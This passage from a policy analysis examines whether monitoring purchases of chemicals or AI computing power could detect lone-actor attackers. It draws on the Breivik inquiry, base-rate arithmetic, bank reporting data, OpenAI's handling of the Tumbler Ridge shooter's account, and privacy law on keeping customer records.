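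The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. PST is probably right that a single round of searches on 3 December would have found little, because the most revealing purchases came later. Norwegian rules also allowed it to keep unconfirmed information about a person for only four months, so without new evidence it would have had to delete Breivik's record in early April. But these are reasons to keep checking, and they don't excuse the delay. If the weapons specialist had started work on 28 April, PST would still have had 12 weeks before the attack, while Breivik was making explosives on the farm. PST says in its own review that a visit there would have been more likely to expose him than one to his mother's flat in December.

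PST also considered whether fertiliser sellers might have reported him. It already had a programme of visits to exporters of sensitive goods, and it could have asked fertiliser sellers to report customers who seemed odd. A report in May might have led to a visit to the farm. But PST called this chain of events unrealistic, because it would have required different priorities and more money, and the extra reports might have been mostly irrelevant.

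After the attacks, PST did the work it had not done before and contacted 139 people who had dealt with the companies Breivik used, including 29 from the December list. It had concerns about 12 of them. Five turned out to be interested in fireworks, one was making drugs and another was importing chemicals for a business. PST gave special attention to two people, both on the December list, because it suspected them of buying chemicals for explosives, and the police arrested one of them.

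Two in 139 is a far higher share than would be expected among ordinary shoppers. The customs adviser's search had already excluded nearly everyone with an innocent reason to buy chemicals, so the 41 names were few enough for a security service to check. PST failed to check them mainly for organisational reasons.

### How chips differ from chemicals

The table compares the two products on the four conditions for input monitoring.

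| Condition | Bomb-making chemicals | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| The plan requires the input | Yes for most home-made bombs, but not for attacks with knives or vehicles | Only if the person runs or alters a model, not for using a hosted chatbot |
| The input is hard to replace | Partly, because some ingredients have alternatives | No, because a gaming card, a laptop or a rented chip may all do the job |
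| There are few suppliers | No, there are many shops and websites | Few companies make chips, but many sell or rent them |
| Innocent purchases are rare | Often true of private purchases in concentrated form, but not of fertiliser | No, private purchases are common and nearly all innocent |

Chemicals meet the first three conditions poorly, yet the FBI still caught Aldawsari, so the fourth condition explains most of the difference. It also explains why the Norwegian search worked so well. By ignoring companies, the adviser removed most of the lawful trade in chemicals from his results. A similar search for gaming cards would exclude businesses but still return everyone who bought a card to play video games.

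Concentration limits can also make suspicious purchases easier to notice. Once the law bans private sales of a strong acid, most people with an everyday use for it switch to a weaker product. A private customer who still asks for the strong acid is then unusual, and the seller has a clear reason to ask why.

Doing the same with gaming cards would be hard, because drawing a game and running a language model use much the same arithmetic. In February 2021, Nvidia launched a gaming card that slowed down if it detected cryptocurrency mining, but a month later the company accidentally released a software update that removed the limit. A similar limit on AI would also annoy ordinary players, since many games now use AI to sharpen the picture.

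Chips also last for years, so someone who already owns a gaming card need not buy anything more. A bomb-maker uses up chemicals and may have to buy more. Breivik kept buying for months after PST received his name, and each purchase was another chance to notice him.

Combinations of purchases also reveal less when the goods are computing hardware. Aldawsari's acids and phenol were more suspicious together than apart, but a graphics card, a large power supply and extra memory are the normal parts of a good gaming computer. For a biological attack, the suspicious combination would be of laboratory supplies, which a chip seller would not see.

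PST and the 22 July Commission also disagreed about privacy. PST warned that monitoring purchases would mean keeping information on many people who had bought lawful products. The Commission replied that recording a few unusual purchases is less intrusive than the methods security services use to discover whether someone has violent intentions. That is a good argument when the records cover 41 customers of one chemicals seller, but it is much weaker for graphics cards, because there would be no obvious way to choose a few unusual purchases.

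### What compute suppliers could copy

One lesson from the chemical cases is that a seller's staff need to know they can report a suspicious customer without proof of a crime. The freight company in Texas was not an expert on explosives, but it called the police about a parcel. Cloud companies already have employees who review requests for more chips, and a short course could teach them whom to call if a customer mentions wanting to hurt someone.

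Suppliers also need legal permission to report their concerns. Norway's customs law generally allowed officials to give the police information only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a crime punishable by more than six months in prison. The inquiry questioned whether customs had acted lawfully in sending PST the earlier list of eight importers, none of whom customs specifically suspected. The inquiry also pointed out that PST needed less suspicion to bug someone than a customs officer needed to report worrying items in a suitcase. A law on reporting by compute suppliers would have to specify what they may disclose, or their lawyers would probably advise them not to report.

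A named contact is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on the reports. PST gave customs a contact in November 2010, before the list arrived, but had not decided who would investigate what customs sent. EU sellers must report a suspicious purchase within 24 hours. Requiring the authority to assign the report to an investigator within another 24 hours would have addressed the failure in Norway more directly.

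Compute reports could easily get stuck in the same way. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles chip exports, CISA works on computer security and the FBI investigates terrorism. Each agency might think a cloud company's report about an American who rented one chip and talked about a virus was a job for one of the others.

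## Turning reports into investigations

Even if one government agency handled the reports about computing power, it would still have to decide which customers to investigate. Dangerous customers are so rare that, without other evidence against the customer, a report would almost always concern a harmless person.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a country's cloud companies have 5 million customers, ten of whom are planning serious harm. A test that flags 80% of dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find eight of the ten, but it would also flag about 50,000 harmless people, so only 0.016% of the flagged customers would be dangerous. If officers spent an hour on each flagged customer, the work would take about 28 people a year, and an hour is rarely enough to clear someone.

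Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives, shows what would improve this result. It is simplest in terms of odds, which here compare the number of dangerous customers with the number of harmless ones:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a dangerous customer is to trigger the signal than a harmless one. For this test it is 80% ÷ 1%, or 80. Before the test, the odds that a customer is dangerous are 10 to 4,999,990, or about 1 to 500,000. Multiplying these odds by 80 gives about 1 to 6,250, which is the same 0.016%.

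A more accurate test would help, but not enough. With a tenth as many false alarms, officers would still have to clear 5,000 harmless people to find eight dangerous ones. A flagged customer would be as likely to be dangerous as harmless only if the test wrongly flagged just eight people in 5 million.

A second signal can do much more, provided it is independent of the first. Independence means that, among harmless customers, those flagged by the test are no more likely than the rest to show the second signal, and that the same is true among dangerous customers. The table assumes that 50% of dangerous customers and 0.05% of harmless ones show the second signal, which makes it 1,000 times more likely for a dangerous customer. It therefore raises the odds that a flagged customer is dangerous from 1:6,250 to 1,000:6,250, a probability of about 14%.

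| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 10 | 4,999,990 | 0.0002% |
| Flagged by the test | 8 | about 50,000 | 0.016% |
| Flagged, and showing the second signal | 4 | about 25 | 14% |

A small team could investigate 29 people properly. But six of the ten dangerous customers would no longer be on the list.

These invented numbers probably make purchase monitoring look more effective than it would be. CNA's *Domestic Terrorism and Histories of Violence Perpetration* (2026) describes a database of 319 non-Islamist perpetrators who carried out terrorist attacks in the United States from 2001 to 2020. That is about 16 a year, or one for every 16 million adults, compared with one customer in 500,000 in the example. The database excludes Islamist attackers and people whose plans never became attacks, so the number of people planning violence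 was higher. But few of them would have needed to buy computing power.

A likelihood ratio of 80 is also an optimistic assumption. Harmless and dangerous fine-tuning jobs leave much the same usage records, so the true ratio for a small rental may be close to 1. Screening would then depend entirely on the second signal, which would leave five dangerous customers among about 2,500 harmless ones.

### What could serve as the second signal

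For a signal to have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, no more than one harmless person in 1,000 can show it, even if every dangerous person does. Few personal traits or opinions are that rare. In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 people from an online survey panel in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. They asked 706 of the panel the most sensitive questions directly. The table shows some of the answers and the highest likelihood ratio each could have, which is 1 divided by the share of the public who gave that answer.

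| What people said about themselves | Share of the public | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% | 5 |
| Expressed a desire to hurt others | 12.8% | 8 |
| Interacted with extremists online | 10.9% | 9 |
| Searched online for extremist material | 7.1% | 14 |
| Had access to a stockpile of weapons | 3.3% | 30 |
| Joined an extremist group | 0.1% (one person) | about 700 |

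Only membership of an extremist group has a ratio close to 1,000. Intelligence work on groups already covers that link, and lone actors usually lack it. People may also have avoided giving embarrassing answers, which would make the true ratios even lower.

Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor predicts violent extremism. Members of the public were more likely than the terrorists in the study to have had money problems or to have felt disrespected, both of which people might expect to be warning signs. This difference may be partly because the researchers learned about the terrorists from news and court records, which can easily omit such things.

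Threats of violence are more informative than most opinions, but they are common. According to CNA, 68.4% of violent extremists express a desire for violence, compared with 6.6% to 7.4% of the general population. The likelihood ratio is therefore about ten. Adding this signal to the test in the hypothetical example would raise the share of flagged customers who are dangerous from 0.016% to 0.16%. A detailed threat against a named place must be much rarer and so more useful, though no study here measures how much.

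Orders for dangerous microbes or bomb-making chemicals could have a very high ratio, because private individuals so seldom place them. But such an order would justify an enquiry on its own, as Aldawsari's order for phenol did. A record of chip rental would add little to that decision, though it might help investigators judge how far the plan had gone. Someone planning a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign would never place such an order.

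A tip from a relative may be the most promising signal, since relatives can notice a change in someone they know well. It is hard to estimate how many tips a service would receive if it encouraged everyone to report. In the panel survey, 7.8% of people had at some time witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. If that held for all British adults, about 4 million people would have something to report, although many might have seen the same threat.

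Signals are also less independent than they seem. Suppose the test flags people who fine-tune biological models, and the second signal is an order for laboratory supplies, which biologists also place. If 5% of the harmless flagged customers place such orders, instead of 0.05%, the two signals together pick out 2,500 harmless customers along with the four dangerous ones, and the share who are dangerous falls from 14% to 0.16%. Threats and tips can overlap too, because a customer's sister may call the police about the same online post that a company has already reported. An officer who treats the two reports as separate evidence will overestimate the danger.

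### How lone attackers came to notice

In 2019 the FBI published a study of 52 lone offenders who carried out terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015 without direction from any group. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), 96% had produced writing or videos for others to see, and 83% had previously behaved in a hostile or aggressive way. In 25% of the cases, at least one other person had learned of the research, planning or preparation. Bystanders had expressed concern at some point in every case.

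The study had no comparison group, and nobody knows how many people cause similar concern but never attack anyone, so the last finding doesn't show that the attacks could have been prevented. The FBI also studied only attacks that took place, which left out anyone a worried relative had reported in time to stop an attack. The 25% figure is therefore probably too low for lone plotters in general.

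Research on mass shooters, most of whom are not terrorists, gives more detail about these warnings. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who committed such shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told someone that they intended to do harm. Only 35, about a fifth of the whole sample, had mentioned a shooting. The other 44 had spoken of violence in general terms.

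Of the 79 who told someone, 52 told them in person and ten online. Fifteen told a colleague or boss, fourteen told a wife or girlfriend, and two told the police. Of the 21 attackers aged 20 or younger, 18 (86%) told someone, compared with 41% of older attackers. Peterson and colleagues cite other studies of mass shooters that found higher rates, including 58% of 115 shooters in the largest earlier study. The rates depend on how each study defined a warning and on how well journalists and courts documented the cases.

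Most of these warnings went to people who saw the attacker at home or at work, and very few would have reached a company that sells chips or rents out servers. In its summary of the FBI study, the US Department of Justice says such attacks are hard to predict but may be preventable if people recognise and report worrying behaviour early. This supports training families, schools and employers, but offers little support for monitoring purchases.

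Professional assessment can help once someone has come to the authorities' attention. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes a test by Challacombe and Lucas of the TRAP-18, a checklist of warning signs. Its scores correctly classified 75.9% of 58 American anti-government offenders as violent or nonviolent. Thirty of the 58 were violent, so calling them all violent would have been right 52% of the time. If the checklist were equally accurate for both kinds of offender, its likelihood ratio would be about 3. That is useful for ranking a few dozen suspects but has almost no value for searching 5 million customers.

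More recent research suggests that "lone" is a matter of degree. CNA's *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025) scored attackers on their links to others, including accomplices, training, and friends or relatives who were already radicalised. It found that the scores did not form separate clusters of loners and group members, and that attackers with weaker links tended to be more lethal. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* seems to disagree, describing lone actors as generally less capable and less destructive than organised groups. The two can be reconciled because CNA compared non-Islamist attackers within the United States, while CSIS was referring to organisations that train and support their members.

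In 2022 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged lone actors the most lethal domestic extremist threat, according to CNA. The US intelligence agencies' annual assessment for 2026 calls lone offenders and very small cells inside the country the main near-term terrorist risk, as summarised in Particle News' *U.S. Intelligence Report Says Lone-Offender Attacks Are the Most Likely Terror Threat*. Officials counted at least three Islamist attacks and at least 15 disrupted plotters in 2025. About half of those involved had been in contact with Islamist terrorists online, so intelligence work focused on groups still had contacts to find in many of these cases.

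### What happens to reports from banks

American banks have been reporting on their customers for decades. In the year to September 2025, they and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, the American version of suspicious-transaction reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million automatic reports of cash transactions above $10,000.

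The police appear to use a small share of these reports, though the evidence is patchy. A study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, found that about 4% of 640,000 suspicious-activity reports from 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure is old, and it may be biased because banks want fewer reporting duties. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a more neutral source from the office that audits the US government for Congress, covers the automatic cash reports. It found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This could overstate use, because an agency may open a report and not use it, or understate it, because an investigator can read a summary without opening the report.

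Few agencies know whether the reports produce results. In the audit office's survey, an estimated 13% of agencies kept track of how they used cash reports, and only two agencies described measuring results such as convictions. Without that information, the authorities cannot tell banks which kinds of report to stop sending.

According to FinCEN, bank reports, including the automatic ones, had links to 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations in 2025, and people under investigation for international terrorism appeared in 636 suspicious-activity reports that year. That is about one in 7,500 of all the suspicious-activity reports filed, which is close to the share of flagged customers who are dangerous in the hypothetical example. The comparison is rough because most bank reports concern fraud or money laundering, and the count leaves out domestic terrorism.

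The reports help far more with people already under investigation than with finding new suspects. In 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in 2025, the main subject had at least one bank filing, but only 11.7% of the cases began with one. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that about 275 cases began this way, but it seems to count only those that began with a suspicious-activity report. The same method gives about 308 for all bank filings.

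Anthony argues that if most reports are useful only after the police have noticed a crime, the police should get the information with a warrant. That is a good argument against automatic reports on millions of lawful cash payments. It is less convincing against reports of real suspicion, because a count of cases gives a prevented mass killing the same weight as a tax fraud. The count also covers only one agency, because FinCEN did not publish the number of FBI investigations that began with a report.

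Banks have good reason to report too much. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in 2025, whereas a needless report takes only some staff time. A lawyer at Adams & Reese recalls that many reports described large cash movements or unusual but lawful behaviour, and often left out information investigators needed. Banks also wrote long explanations of why they had not reported someone, in case an examiner asked.

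In October 2025 the authorities told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a report, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. In FinCEN's announcement, a Treasury official said that reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". Cloud companies would probably file too many reports, as banks have, if a law punished them for missing a dangerous customer but never for sending a worthless report.

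### When to call the police

AI companies face a similar choice, and they often know much more about the user than a bank or a chip seller does. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection found a ChatGPT account that the company judged to be furthering violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it decided not to refer the case because it saw no credible or imminent planning.

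On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two of them family members at home and six at a local school. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack and that the police confirmed this. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it also says that the user had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to call the police.

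Several lawsuits now dispute how OpenAI made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a claim that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claim. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued in California, alleging a failure to warn.

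OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. That distress is a real concern because many people write violent fiction or describe violent thoughts when they are unwell, and a visit from armed officers could make matters worse. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who revealed their plans were often suicidal, and warned that a badly judged response would discourage others from speaking.

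Still, a rule that requires imminent danger is poorly suited to plans that take a long time. The shooting came about eight months after OpenAI banned the account, and a biological attack could take at least as long to prepare. For unusually detailed or persistent plans, a company could drop the imminence requirement but still require a credible threat. The public accounts don't include enough detail to tell whether these conversations would have met that standard.

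The police and OpenAI also held different evidence. Officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, while OpenAI knew what the user had been writing. These facts would have been more worrying together than separately, though they may not have been fully independent, since both could have had the same cause. OpenAI had no access to the police records, so only a referral could have brought the two together. It is unknown whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police already knew about the household and the danger of guns there.

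A lower threshold produces too many referrals. Suppose a society would accept 10,000 needless police enquiries to prevent one mass killing, and every correct referral would prevent one. A company should then report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 1 in 10,000. The flagged customers in the hypothetical example each have a 1 in 6,250 chance, so the company should report all 50,000 of them. Each report is reasonable by itself, but the police could not investigate them all properly. Doubtful cases could go to a specialist team that can check police records before sending an officer. This would save time and reduce the harm to innocent users, but the team would still need a limit on how many cases it received.

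OpenAI's staff could read the conversations and still disagreed about what they meant. A cloud company that rents out chips would have far less information.

### Records of lawful customers

Any system for combining reports has to keep information about people who have done nothing wrong. In the United States, the constitutional protection for records held by businesses is limited. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no protected privacy interest in the bank's records. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), it required a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A receipt for a graphics card looks like the bank records in Miller, but detailed logs of what someone does on a rented machine are harder to classify.

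The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing or communication services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. It makes an exception for emergencies in which the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A cloud company could probably use this exception to report a customer who announced an attack, but not one whose rental merely looked odd. Congress would therefore have to authorise wider reporting by cloud companies. The Act does not cover shops that sell graphics cards, so they are freer to report customers to the police.

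European Union law is stricter about keeping data in bulk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must have a specific purpose for holding personal data and may keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. It also limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which could include closing a customer's account after an automatic alert.

The EU's highest court has applied similar principles to governments. In 2014 it struck down a law that required telephone and internet companies to store everyone's communications records for at least six months. In 2022 it ruled that authorities could not keep air passengers' data for longer than six months unless objective evidence connected the passenger to a risk of terrorism or serious crime. A permanent register of everyone who had rented a chip would be hard to defend under that reasoning.

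American checks on European customers might also lead to legal challenges. Allison and Triolo warned that privacy activists could cite the proposed cloud rules as another reason to challenge the legal basis for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. Many businesses that have nothing to do with AI rely on that legal basis.

### Judging who looks suspicious

The FBI study does not support relying on a stereotype, as a salesperson or reviewer with little evidence may do. According to UPI (2019), being male was the only characteristic the FBI's profilers found in all 52 attackers. Since about half of all adults are men, being male has a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The head of the FBI unit that did the research said there was "no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding who is a threat.

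Origin would have been a poor basis for suspicion in that sample. According to HSToday, 90% of the attackers were born in the United States, 65% were white and 13% had a Middle Eastern background. A company that looked mainly at foreign customers would have missed nearly all of them while burdening many innocent people. Mental illness is also a poor guide, because only a quarter of the attackers had a diagnosed psychiatric disorder, and such disorders are common among people who harm nobody.

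Rules about conduct are fairer and probably more accurate. A company can train staff to report what a customer said or did, and can forbid them to give nationality or religion as a reason. But staff still have to interpret conduct, and one reviewer may treat a vague answer about the purpose of a rental as evasive while another attributes it to poor English. The authority could check for bias by comparing how often reports about different groups prove groundless, but it would have to collect sensitive information about the people reported.

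### Narrow triggers and deletion rules

Supporters of compute monitoring reply that it need not collect much information. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) acknowledges the privacy problems but suggests that monitors built into chips could record a few facts, such as whether a training run exceeds a threshold, without collecting the training data. Allison and Triolo note that US officials could defend the proposed cloud checks as narrowly targeted, because the reports on AI training would at first cover only a handful of foreign companies.

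Both replies are convincing for large developers, but a threshold that excludes ordinary customers would also exclude lone actors. A narrow trigger for lone actors would have to depend on conduct, such as making an explicit threat, and many of them might never make one to a company.

Another way to limit the intrusion is to let investigators ask about particular people. Under US banking law, agencies already send FinCEN the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and banks search their records for matches. According to FinCEN, there were 1,065 such requests in 2025, covering 6,883 people or organisations, and 58 of the requests were about terrorism. With a similar system for cloud companies, investigators could find out whether a suspect was renting chips without producing reports on other customers. This would be useful for following up a tip from a relative,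 but it could not identify someone nobody suspected.

Deleting reports after a set period can limit the harm from groundless ones. Bank reports seem to lose much of their value soon after filing. The audit office found that agencies had opened 5.7% of cash reports within three years of filing, and 7.6% of the 2014 reports within nine years. The two figures cover different groups of reports, but they suggest that deleting reports after three years would lose only about a quarter of those that agencies eventually open.

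Very short retention limits, such as Norway's four months, make it more likely that slow plans like Breivik's will be missed. A law could instead require that a report be deleted after a year or two unless an independent second signal had appeared and a judge approved keeping it longer. That would give separate warnings some time to accumulate without keeping a lawful customer's name on file for life.
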